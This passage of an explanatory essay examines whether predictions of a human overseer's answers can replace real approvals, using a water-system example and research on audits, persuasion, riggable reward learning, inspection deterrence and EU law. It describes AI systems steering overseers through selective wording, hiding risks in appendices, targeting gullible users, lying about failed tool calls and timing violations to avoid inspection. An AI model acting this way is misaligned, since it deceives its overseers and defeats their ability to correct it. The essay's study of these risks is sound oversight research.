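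Developers can also collect new human answers as the system learns and retrain the predictor on them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that this slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round.

### How many answers to audit

A developer can check whether a predictor is still accurate by auditing randomly chosen cases, as with Christiano's coin. A person answers each case without seeing the prediction. A miss is a case where the AI went ahead but the overseer would have refused.

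If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding no misses in n audited cases is (1 − m)ⁿ. For a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and 3,000 cases, this is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or just under 5%. So it takes about 3,000 audits without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With one miss, the number needed rises to about 4,700, and with two, to about 6,300. Christiano's coin would produce 100 consultations in ten million decisions, and even if none found a miss, they could only show that the rate is below about 3%.

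One engineer can do 3,000 audits in 50 hours at a minute each. At three hours each, which would bring the answers closer to considered verdicts, they would take more than four engineers a year. That is still far fewer than the 80 engineers needed to review every decision for a minute. But a miss rate just under 1 in 1,000 means almost 10,000 misses in ten million decisions. The result also covers only the period from which the cases came, so the audit has to start again if conditions change.

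The calculation assumes that the auditors are right. If they noticed only 14% of bad actions, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did, 3,000 clean audits would show only that the true miss rate is below about 7 in 1,000. Random error can also make the predictor look worse than it is. An auditor who wrongly refuses 1% of good actions will report about 30 misses in 3,000 cases even if the predictor makes no mistakes. A second person can quickly recheck those 30 cases, but nobody rechecks the bad actions that the first auditor approved.

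Developers can use auditors' time better by checking doubtful cases more often. In *Active Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Brawand, Peterson and colleagues (2026) choose cases for human review in proportion to the predictor's remaining uncertainty, then reweight the results. For example, if a developer audits one in ten doubtful cases and one in 500 confident ones, each audited doubtful case counts as ten and each audited confident one as 500. The confident cases still need some chance of review because the predictor can be wrong about them too.

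### Correcting many predictions with a few answers

A statistical method called prediction-powered inference combines a small number of real answers with a large number of predictions. Suppose the city wants to know what share of last year's ten million valve adjustments its engineers would have refused. The predictor's estimate is 2%. Engineers then review 1,000 random adjustments and refuse 30, but the predictor had predicted 21 refusals. The predictor was 0.9 percentage points too low on these cases, so the corrected estimate is 2.9%.

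*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula. If ŷ is a prediction, y a real answer, N the number of cases with only a prediction and n the number with both, then

estimate = (λ/N) Σ ŷ + (1/n) Σ (y − λŷ).

The first sum runs over the N cases and the second over the n cases. The weight λ, which was 1 in the example, sets how much the predictions count. When λ is 0, the estimate is the average of the real answers. The estimate is right on average for any fixed λ, even if the predictor is biased.

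The predictions make the estimate more precise only if they track the real answers case by case. Let ρ be the correlation between the two. With a good choice of λ and a very large N, the variance of the estimate falls by a fraction ρ² at best. A thousand real answers are then worth as much as the following number without predictions:

| Correlation ρ | 1,000 real answers are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 (the average for Peng and colleagues' twins) | 1,042 |
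| 0.5 | 1,333 |
| 0.9 | 5,263 |

The method corrects the total but doesn't identify which adjustments the predictor got wrong. The city learns that its engineers would have refused about 290,000 adjustments rather than 200,000, which may be reason enough to stop relying on the predictor.

Wang and colleagues use the same mathematics to work out how many people a predictor can replace. It can replace a share s of the human answers without losing precision only if ρ² is greater than s. That means a correlation above 0.32 to replace a tenth of the answers, 0.71 to replace half, and 0.95 to replace nine tenths. None of their 12 experiments reached 0.32. A predictor of routine approvals might do much better, but it would need a perfect correlation to replace every answer. And its developer can estimate the correlation only from cases that people have also answered.

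## How a good model of the overseer makes the answer easier to shape

A more accurate predictor lets a developer ask the overseer fewer questions. It can also help an AI steer the overseer's answers to the questions it still asks, because a model that predicts a person well will often capture how her answers depend on how a question is worded.

For illustration, suppose the water system wants to close a treatment plant without arranging a backup supply, which is a bad plan. It can describe the plan in four ways, none of which contains a false statement:

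| Description | Chance that the reviewer approves |
|---|---|
| Opens with the number of homes that could lose water | 5% |
| Lists the risks before the benefits | 10% |
| Lists the benefits before the risks | 15% |
| Calls the closure routine maintenance and mentions the missing backup in an appendix | 50% |

An AI that knows nothing about the reviewer can only pick a description at random, which gets approval 20% of the time on average. An AI with a good model of her picks the last one and gets approval 50% of the time. An AI with a rougher model, which can tell only that the last two descriptions work better than the first two, still gets approval 32.5% of the time.

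Now suppose that she approves this plan 20% of the time however the AI describes it. Even a perfect model of her is then no help in choosing a description, because

gain from the model = highest chance of approval − average chance of approval,

which is 30 percentage points in the first case and zero in the second. If the AI picks a description at random, its uncertainty about her answer beforehand is 0.72 bits in both cases, so the number of bits doesn't reveal whether the wording can steer her. The AI that exploits her even ends up less sure of her answer, since a 50% chance of approval is a full bit of uncertainty. It is exploiting the presentation effect, not her unpredictability as such.

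An AI can also exploit random error by resubmitting the plan until she approves, but that doesn't require a model of her. A limit of one submission per plan would prevent this, but the AI could still choose the description she is most likely to approve. Private knowledge is harder to get around. A reviewer who knows that the city's other plant is about to fail will reject the plan under all four descriptions, so the AI would have a better chance with a different reviewer.

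*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) lists other ways an AI that understands the people it questions could shape their answers. It could choose whom to ask, wait until they are tired, or ask ambiguous or leading questions. It could also choose its examples. People tend to react differently to diverting a train so that it kills one person than to pushing someone in front of a train, though the two cases are formally similar. An AI that learns general rules from such cases could ask about whichever one leads to the rule it prefers.

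### Steering players through a model of their choices

*Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) tested whether an AI could use a model of people to steer them. In the first game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, an AI adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to make each square pay exactly 25 times over the whole game, so neither was better overall. It tried to make players choose one square, the target, as often as possible.

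The researchers first trained a small neural network to predict the choices of 484 people who had played without an adversary. They then trained the adversary by trial and error against this network in place of a human player.

When 157 new people played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% that would be expected from equal payouts. Simulations show that the adversary did this by making the target pay out early on, until the player favoured it, and then using up the other square's payouts in rounds when it predicted the player would not choose that square. The timing of the payouts influenced the player's choices, as the wording influences the answer in the water example.

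The adversary did better against the network it had trained on than against people. The network chose the target 76.4% of the time. An AI that tests its tactics only on its own model may therefore overestimate how well they will work on real people. The quality of the model also mattered. The researchers trained another adversary against a standard learning algorithm instead of a model of people. Against the network that imitated people, this adversary raised the target's share to only 58.1%, less than a third of the other adversary's gain.

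An adversary can have some effect without knowing anything about the individual. In a second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape but not when they saw a rare one. The adversary received no information about the player and could change only the order of the shapes. Players made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In a third game, players could invest money with an AI over ten rounds. The experimenters tripled each investment, and the AI decided how much to pay back. One AI, trained on a model of people to maximise its own earnings, repaid generously at first to win trust, then cut its repayments and returned nothing in the last round. The same model can also serve the opposite goal. Another AI, trained on it to make both sides' earnings equal, got closer to equality than random repayments did.

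These were simple games with very small stakes, and the players had no colleagues to consult. The results are good evidence that an AI can steer people by using a model of their choices, but we can learn little from them about how far it could steer a water committee.

### Learning which users to mislead

The researchers gave the adversaries an explicit model of people, but training on approval can teach an AI to treat some people differently from others even if nobody intends it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about harmful urges, such as a wish to take drugs. Some rewarded the chatbot for encouraging the urge, and the rest rewarded it for sound advice.

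Even when only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background information and encouraged only them. That information included hints that these users were gullible or depended on the chatbot, but the chatbot also learned to target them when other cues replaced those hints.

Such behaviour is hard to find. The chatbot trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. A developer who read 100 random conversations would have a 13% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

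In another setting, the chatbot tried to book a trip, but the booking tool failed. It learned to say that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about this. Instead, it learned to avoid bad ratings by talking users out of the trip, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

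Language models also played the users in these experiments, and the researchers deliberately made some of these simulated users easy to exploit. The result shows what training can produce if such people exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues point out that paid raters are harder to target because the model usually has no information about the person who will rate its answer. It can still use tactics that work on most people, but not ones that depend on a particular rater's weaknesses. A city could similarly hide which engineer will review a proposal. This would work less well with a committee of five that questions the AI every week, since the questions could reveal a lot about the members.

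### Open and covert persuasion

Overseers also respond to arguments, and language models have become very good at arguing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which online participants discussed British policies with an AI or a person, without being told which. The AI moved their views by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points for elite debaters. Among participants who had opposed the policy they discussed, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group of human persuaders. An overseer who is inclined to refuse resembles these opponents, although she probably knows more about her subject than they did about theirs.

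The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it could provide. It wrote about 294 words per message, compared with 54 for the debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart. When the researchers limited the AI to the length and speed of human messages, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Limiting the length of proposals might therefore reduce an AI's influence over a committee, though a short proposal can also leave out something the members need to know.

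In one experiment, covert persuasion had much less effect than open persuasion. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some of them, the chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. After eight weeks, this had shifted support for a specific basic income proposal by about 1 percentage point, within the margin of error. A single openly persuasive conversation shifted it by 21 points.

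One reason was that the chatbot rarely had an opportunity to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw a mention. Even among those who saw its arguments, the estimated effect was about a fifth as large as in the open conversation. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, also contrasts the strong results in experiments with a lack of evidence that AI is persuading people in everyday life.

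An AI under oversight already has an audience, because each request for approval puts its case in front of someone who has to decide. The open conversations are therefore probably the better guide to how far an AI could sway an overseer. Knowing that the AI is trying to persuade her may not protect her, since participants in those conversations readily noticed the attempt and their views still shifted.

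The effects in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues faded from 12.9 points to 1.9 among participants who answered again five to ten months later. That matters for public opinion, but it is little help to a committee that votes on the day it reads the proposal.

Some influence of this kind is acceptable. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. An AI that gives a committee good reasons to approve a good plan is doing its job. A rise in approvals is worrying if it includes bad plans, as in the example with four descriptions.

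### Does it help to know the person?

Most of this persuasion didn't depend on a detailed model of the individual, and the evidence on whether such a model adds much is mixed. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4, given personal information about its opponents, had 81% higher odds of persuading them than people without that information did. But this compares an informed AI with uninformed people, so the difference can't all be attributed to the personal information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that the gains from such information were small compared with those from larger models and further training.

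A wrong model of the person can also make persuasion less effective. In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026), charity appeals tailored to the reader raised more money than general appeals in one study but not in another. Appeals tailored to the wrong kind of reader consistently did worse than general ones.

These results fit the finding that a few facts about a person barely improve predictions of her answers. If the AI can't predict how she differs from other people, it has little basis for tailoring its argument to her. An AI that has sent the same engineer thousands of requests and seen every reply has much more information about them, but none of these experiments tested that case. The AI may not even need to predict how one reviewer differs from others. If most reviewers skip appendices, a model of the typical reviewer is enough for it to pick the fourth description.

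### Choosing which parent to ask

An AI that is still learning what people want has another reason to influence their answers, because those answers decide what it will pursue. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who will adopt whichever career goal a parent names. Becoming a banker is easier than becoming a doctor, so the child would score 10 with the first goal and 1 with the second. What asking a parent amounts to depends on what the parents would say:

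- If they are certain to agree, the child only discovers a fact by asking. The learning process is uninfluenceable, which means that the goal depends on the world and not on what the child does.
- If the child knows that the mother would say banker and the father doctor, it asks the mother. The process is riggable, because the child has in effect chosen its own goal.
- If each parent is equally likely to say either, independently of the other, the child can't make banker more likely by choosing whom to ask. The process is unriggable. But it is not uninfluenceable, because the choice of parent still decides the goal whenever they disagree.

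More formally, a process is unriggable if the expected goal,

Σ P(h | π) e(h),

is the same for every way of behaving π. Here h is a possible course of events, P(h | π) is its probability, and e(h) is the average of the goals the agent might adopt after h, weighted by their probabilities.

A riggable process can lead an agent to do something that is worse by every standard it might adopt. Suppose that asking the mother carries a penalty of 1 under either goal. The child still asks her and scores 9 as a banker, because asking the father would lead to a score of 1 as a doctor. Yet asking the father would be one point better by both the banker's standard and the doctor's.

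An unriggable process can go wrong too. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent. A coin decides whether the agent plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the coin lands, the agent can reverse the goal and want the other side to win. Whether or not it does, there is a 50% chance that it ends up wanting white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An AI could similarly change which plans a committee approves without changing the approval rate, and a city that monitored only the rate would not notice.

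### Making people easier to predict

In the cases so far, the AI has wanted a particular answer or goal. If a developer lets the AI stop asking a reviewer once it predicts her answers accurately enough, it may also have a reason to want her answers to be predictable, whatever they are. It can improve its predictions by learning more about her or by changing how she behaves.

In the example with four descriptions, an AI that cared only about accuracy would choose the first one, predict a refusal and be right 95% of the time. If it wanted both accuracy and approval, it would need a reviewer who approves nearly everything. It might turn the reviewer into one by sending her so many harmless requests that she stops reading them.

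Something similar happened to Anthropic's professional testers, though nobody was trying to make them predictable. They let more of the dangerous commands through as a session went on, so a predictor that always expected approval would have become more accurate as the testers got worse at their job. A developer who took the rising accuracy as a reason to ask people less often would have been reducing human review because the reviewers were missing more dangerous commands.

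This incentive depends on how the developer trains the AI. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of old answers can't improve its score by changing anyone. The danger arises when the predictor also affects the people whose answers it predicts, and training rewards it for the result. Williams and colleagues cite earlier work that found recommender systems trained on user feedback can have incentives to influence their users. To reduce the incentive, a developer could score the predictor only on cases that someone else selects and describes. The developer should also check whether reviewers still catch bad plans, since the predictions can be accurate even if reviewers have stopped reading.

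### When a predicted overseer is harder to manipulate

Work on riggable learning gives some support to Steiner's suggestion that a predicted committee might be harder to manipulate than a real one. Armstrong and colleagues simulated the child as an agent on a grid, with money in one square and a stethoscope in another. In one version, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor". It avoided asking them, because until it had an answer it gave both goals equal weight and could go for the money. The agent calculated a score of 4.9 for doing this, but the score was −0.1 under the goal the parents would have named.

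The researchers also tested an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would say if it went to her. This agent couldn't gain anything by avoiding the question. It went straight to the stethoscope and scored 0.9. In the version where the mother would say banker and the father doctor, it went straight to the money, while the ordinary agent first walked to the mother to hear an answer it already knew. In both versions, acting on the predicted answer was better than having a goal that depended on a real conversation.

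The prediction helped because it concerned an answer that the agent couldn't change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate this condition with an envelope. If people tell an AI to pursue the goal that someone will put in an envelope an hour from now, the AI can write the goal itself. If they tell it to pursue the goal that the person would have written if the AI had never been switched on, forging a note achieves nothing, because a forged note isn't evidence of what the person would have written.

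Predicting what the committee would have said if nobody had switched the AI on works for general instructions, such as how much risk the city will accept to its water supply. It is harder to apply to a specific proposal, such as the AI's plan to close the plant, because the committee would never have heard of the plan and would have no opinion to predict. Someone has to describe the plan to the imagined committee. If the AI does so, it can choose the description most likely to win approval, just as it could with the real committee.

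The AI can also try far more descriptions on a predictor than a real committee would read. If one description in 100 would win approval for a bad plan, an AI that tried 1,000 independent ones would almost certainly find one that did. That description might exploit the predictor's mistakes as well as the reviewer's weaknesses. The AI could run the same search before approaching a real reviewer, but she might become suspicious, call the plant or show the proposal to a colleague. A predicted reviewer does these things only if the predictor models them.

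The city could limit the search by having someone else describe each plan in a fixed format. It could also have the predictor estimate the chance of approval under several descriptions and use the lowest estimate. In the example, the bad plan's estimated chance of approval would then be 5% instead of 50%. Using the lowest estimate would also hold back some good plans that sound alarming when described badly.

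Training the predictor on answers from before the AI's deployment would protect the prediction from the AI's influence, but those answers become outdated as people and conditions change. Newer answers may already reflect how the AI has been wording its proposals, and a predictor trained on them would treat that influence as the committee's own opinion.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process is almost certainly riggable if people can modify it while it runs. To make one uninfluenceable, designers would have to decide a lot in advance, including what counts as asking and who counts as a parent. A city that wants its committee to be able to change its mind will therefore probably have to accept some risk of manipulation, and limit that risk by controlling what the AI can show the members and how often it can ask them.

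## What a human answer does besides inform

Suppose the city has solved these problems. Nobody can manipulate its predictor, which predicts with near certainty that the committee would approve the next plant closure. The AI would then learn almost nothing from the vote. But a vote can also authorise the closure, discourage the AI from breaking rules and settle who is responsible if homes lose water. Steiner concludes that the meeting is unnecessary, which follows only if a vote does nothing except inform the AI.

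### A signature that everyone expects

When a couple sells a house, the buyer and the bank usually know that both partners will sign. The sale still needs their signatures, because nobody else can supply them. A signature can be predictable and still serve its purpose, as long as it is hard to forge.

Engineers can build a control system that requires people's actual approval, even when an AI can predict it. Suppose each committee member holds a secret key, and the controller shuts down a plant only after it receives digital signatures from three of the five members. A digital signature is a number computed from the key and the exact text of the shutdown plan. The controller can check a signature without knowing the key, but nobody can feasibly produce one without the key. Even if the AI is certain that all five members will approve, it can't shut down the plant until three of them sign.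 If it then changes a word of the plan, the signatures no longer match.

The difference matters most when the committee would refuse. Suppose the AI is 99% sure of a refusal but would close the plant anyway if it could. While the controller requires real signatures, the AI has a 1% chance of getting its way by asking. If the city reprograms the controller to accept the AI's forecast as the committee's answer, the AI can close the plant by falsely reporting that it predicts a yes. An honest AI that misjudged the committee could also close the plant without its approval.

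Something other than a human could hold the keys. Claude Code's classifier is separate from the coding agent, so the agent can't run a blocked command by predicting that the classifier would allow it. A city could also give the keys to a separate predictor. And signatures don't help much if the AI has talked the committee into signing. So the need for a lock is a reason not to let the acting AI answer for its overseer, but it doesn't show that the overseer must be a person.

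### Hypothetical consent

A stronger reason to involve people is that the plant isn't the AI's to close. The city might reply that the closure has the members' authority anyway, because they would have approved it if asked. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised this kind of reasoning in *The Original Position* (1973), arguing that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all". He was responding to John Rawls, who had defended two principles of justice on the ground that people would agree to them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes.

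In one of his examples, two people are playing poker and discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other is about to win and refuses. The first player can say that the other would have agreed to this rule before the game, but if the rule is fair, the imagined agreement only draws attention to its fairness and adds no further reason to follow it.

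Sometimes a hypothetical agreement isn't even evidence of fairness. The player might have accepted the rule beforehand only because he badly wanted a game. Similarly, a predictor may correctly predict that the committee would approve a closure at the end of a long meeting because everyone would want to go home. The members could reasonably be glad that nobody asked them then.

In another example, Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value. On Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. It would be unfair for a court to make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday, even though a prediction that he would sell on Monday would have been correct.

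An actual agreement can bind people or authorise an action even when it was a mistake. If someone signs a contract after misjudging what is good for them, the signature is still a strong reason to hold them to it. Likewise, a committee's vote can authorise closing a plant even if the members would have rejected the closure after another week of study. A prediction of their considered verdict may be a better guide than the vote to whether the plant should close, but it doesn't give anyone permission to close it.

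Philosophers still disagree about how much hypothetical consent can justify. *Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) defends social-contract theories that rely on it. But those theories are meant to justify principles, and the city could accept one and still hold that only a vote counts as the committee's approval.

People can also actually consent to having predictions replace their answers. If the committee votes to use forecasts in place of its own decisions on valve adjustments below a certain size, it authorizes those adjustments and can withdraw that authority later. A developer who turns on auto mode delegates approvals in much the same way, but one who has never noticed that auto mode is the default has consented to much less.

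### Predicting what a patient would choose

Dworkin allowed an exception. A doctor who finds a man unconscious and bleeding may consider whether he would consent to a transfusion if he were conscious. If there is every reason to think he would, that helps to justify the transfusion, even if a religious conversion later leads him to object. He would have agreed at the time, so he lost nothing by not being consulted.

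Hospitals often face less clear-cut versions of this case. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026), about a quarter to a third of hospitalised adults lack the capacity to decide when key decisions are due. Most people leave no written instructions, and *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* (2025) notes that existing instructions often don't fit the situation. A surrogate, usually a relative, then tries to choose as the patient would have, a standard called substituted judgment.

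A 2006 systematic review by David Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68% of the time. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (2026) describes errors on this scale as a challenge to the standard itself. Estranged relatives and court-appointed surrogates often do no better than chance, according to *Predicting patient reported outcome measures* (2024).

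In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. It would use survey data to find how treatment preferences vary with characteristics such as age and sex, then estimate what a particular patient would want. They hoped it would match patients' wishes more often than relatives do and make the decision less distressing for the relatives.

The surrogate accuracy that a predictor has to beat is low. Smucker and colleagues (2000) predicted older patients' choices about life-sustaining treatment by assuming that each patient wanted what most others wanted, and this was as accurate as the surrogates the patients had chosen. But two equally accurate methods can make very different mistakes. Suppose that 70 of 100 patients would want a treatment and 30 would refuse it. A rule that always treats is right for the 70 and wrong for all 30 who would refuse.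 Surrogates who are right 70% of the time in each group are also right for 70 patients. They respect the wishes of 21 of the 30 who would refuse, but they deny treatment to 21 who would want it. Someone has to decide which set of mistakes is worse, because overall accuracy is the same for both.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) reports the objection that patient preference predictors threaten autonomy because they rely on facts such as race, age and income rather than on the patient's own values. In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp and colleagues (2024) propose a version that might avoid this by fine-tuning a language model on material the patient has left behind, such as social media posts. They argue that it is feasible but did not build one. Experiments with digital twins gave mixed evidence on how much personal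 information improves predictions.

Part of the debate over autonomy is about whether it matters how someone reaches the right answer. On one view, respecting a patient means choosing what they would choose, by whatever method. Critics reply that a prediction should use only information that the patient would accept as relevant to their preferences. Earp and colleagues think the personalised version also does better by this standard. Others object that a machine can't appreciate the reasons behind a preference. That seems a good argument against letting the machine decide, but a weak one against showing its estimate to a daughter who can appreciate her father's reasons but may still be wrong about what he would choose.

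*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a 2026 reply by proponents to their critics, stresses that often no treatment is medically superior, so the choice depends on how the patient would weigh the risks and benefits. It also points to the strain on surrogates, who may feel solely responsible for a life-or-death decision. A prediction could relieve some of that strain even if it were no more accurate than the surrogate.

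Surrogates can want a prediction without wanting to give up the decision. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* describes interviews with 26 people who had made decisions as surrogates. Of these, 21 supported using a predictor, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use one because they based decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. Some participants also feared that hospitals might use predictions to deny expensive care.

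This case favours substitution because the patient can't answer and someone has to decide. But an estimate that is wrong a quarter of the time falls well short of Dworkin's "every reason to think" that the man would agree. The water committee is more like a patient who is awake. A doctor with a 99% accurate predictor would still have to ask that patient, who may refuse for a reason nobody foresaw or without giving a reason.

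### The inspection rule

An overseer's answer can also affect what an AI does before the overseer gives it. Suppose the AI running the water system could meet its energy target more easily by letting the emergency tanks run low, which its rules forbid. An inspector who finds a low tank always takes the system off automatic control. The AI can predict her response with certainty, but it doesn't know when she will come.

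Let g be what the AI gains from a violation if nobody catches it, L what it loses if someone does, and p the chance of an inspection that would catch it. On average, the violation brings

(1 − p)g − pL.

Following the rules brings 0, so the AI does better by following them when

p > g/(g + L).

| Gain if not caught | Loss if caught | Chance of inspection must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 10% |
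| 10 | 990 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 91% |

Rare inspections can deter cheating if the penalty is severe enough. But Christiano's coin would trigger an inspection only once in about 100,000 decisions, so the penalty would have to be about 100,000 times the gain from cheating.

The rule also assumes that the inspector notices every violation in what she inspects. If she caught only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers caught, the 10% in the table's top row would rise to 74%. At that catch rate, even inspecting everything would not be enough if the loss were less than about six times the gain.

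Deterrence here depends on the AI being unable to predict when the inspector will come. If she comes on one day in five, chosen at random, she deters any violation that a 10% chance of inspection is enough to deter. Once the AI works out that she never comes at weekends, it can lower the tanks every Saturday, even though her response to a low tank is as certain as before.

Replacing the human overseer with a prediction of her answer removes the deterrent, because the AI loses nothing by ignoring its own forecast that she would object. A separate monitor could replace her as a deterrent only if it could penalize the AI.

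Deterrence also makes a clean record hard to interpret. Suppose 300 inspections have found every tank full. A predictor would be nearly certain that the next tank is full too, so the calculated value of that one inspection would be close to zero. But the tanks may be full because of the inspections. If so, a city that cancelled every inspection whose result it could predict would soon have no inspections, and the predictions would stop being true. The city therefore has to set an inspection rate in advance and keep to it even when inspections find nothing wrong.

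This deterrence works only on an AI that weighs gains against losses and cares about what the overseer can take away. Rob, whose only goal is to benefit Alice, needs no deterrent. An AI that could use a single violation to make itself impossible to stop would have nothing to lose afterwards, so inspections would have to prevent the violation rather than punish it. The rule fits companies and their staff more easily, because regulators can fine them.

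### What European law requires

The law usually holds people and organisations responsible, and some laws require a person to be involved partly for this reason. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, override its output and stop it, and they should be aware of the tendency to rely on it too much.

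These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, but the amendment limits that term to AI whose provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. It excludes AI that only makes the service more efficient. The law might therefore cover a system that guards against contamination but not one that only schedules repairs.

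Article 14 generally doesn't require a human answer before each action. A covered water system could act on predicted answers most of the time, as long as engineers could still monitor and stop it. The rule is stricter for AI that identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, and a prediction that they would confirm it doesn't meet this requirement.

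Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Where the exception rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. Replacing a human decision-maker with a prediction could bring a decision under this article. If a bank replaces a loan officer with a model that predicts what she would decide, no human takes part in the decision, however accurately the model predicts.

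In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups that opposes the amendments, says they would no longer treat such decisions as prohibited with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). KIberblick (*Daten-Omnibus*, 2026) expects the European Parliament to settle its position in February 2027. Parliament and the member states must then negotiate, and the existing article stays in force until they agree.

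### A human who adds nothing

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, thinks requirements like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Green examined 41 policies from around the world and found two basic flaws. People mostly can't do what the policies require, such as spotting an algorithm's mistakes. The policies also make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because human oversight looks like a safeguard but doesn't work as one.

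Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so an agency might avoid it by having an employee approve whatever the algorithm recommends. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice limited this loophole in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A decision can therefore fall under Article 22 even when a human takes the last step, but someone still has to show how little that human contributed.

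Green also warns that human oversight can shift blame from the officials who chose an algorithm, and the company that sold it, to front-line staff. Suppose an engineer has to approve a valve change every 30 seconds. If a change she approved floods a street, the log will have her name in it but not that of the manager who set the pace, even though she had neither the time nor the information to prevent the flood.

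Supporters of substitution can use this to argue that human answers often don't perform the functions claimed for them. If the engineer never refuses, her review doesn't deter the AI from submitting bad changes. The AI may still be unable to forge her signature, but it can easily get a real one. She has formally consented to each change without knowing what most of them were. People whose approvals have become automatic, as with many permission prompts, may lose little when a model takes over. Removing the engineer could even make responsibility clearer, since the city could no longer blame her when something went wrong.

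But the argument shows only that the city needs a different human role, perhaps with fewer decisions and enough time to refuse some of them. It doesn't show that a prediction would serve these functions any better. A committee that approves every closure may still matter if it can refuse, because the AI may have learned to propose only closures that the committee will accept, just as the inspected tanks stay full. A committee that reads nothing would also approve every closure, so the city could submit a deliberately bad plan to help find out which kind it has.

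Green proposes moving the burden of proof from the individual overseer to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then review this justification and evidence, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval. Oversight by a person who clicks yes every 30 seconds would probably fail this test, and the agency would have to find another safeguard or not use the algorithm.
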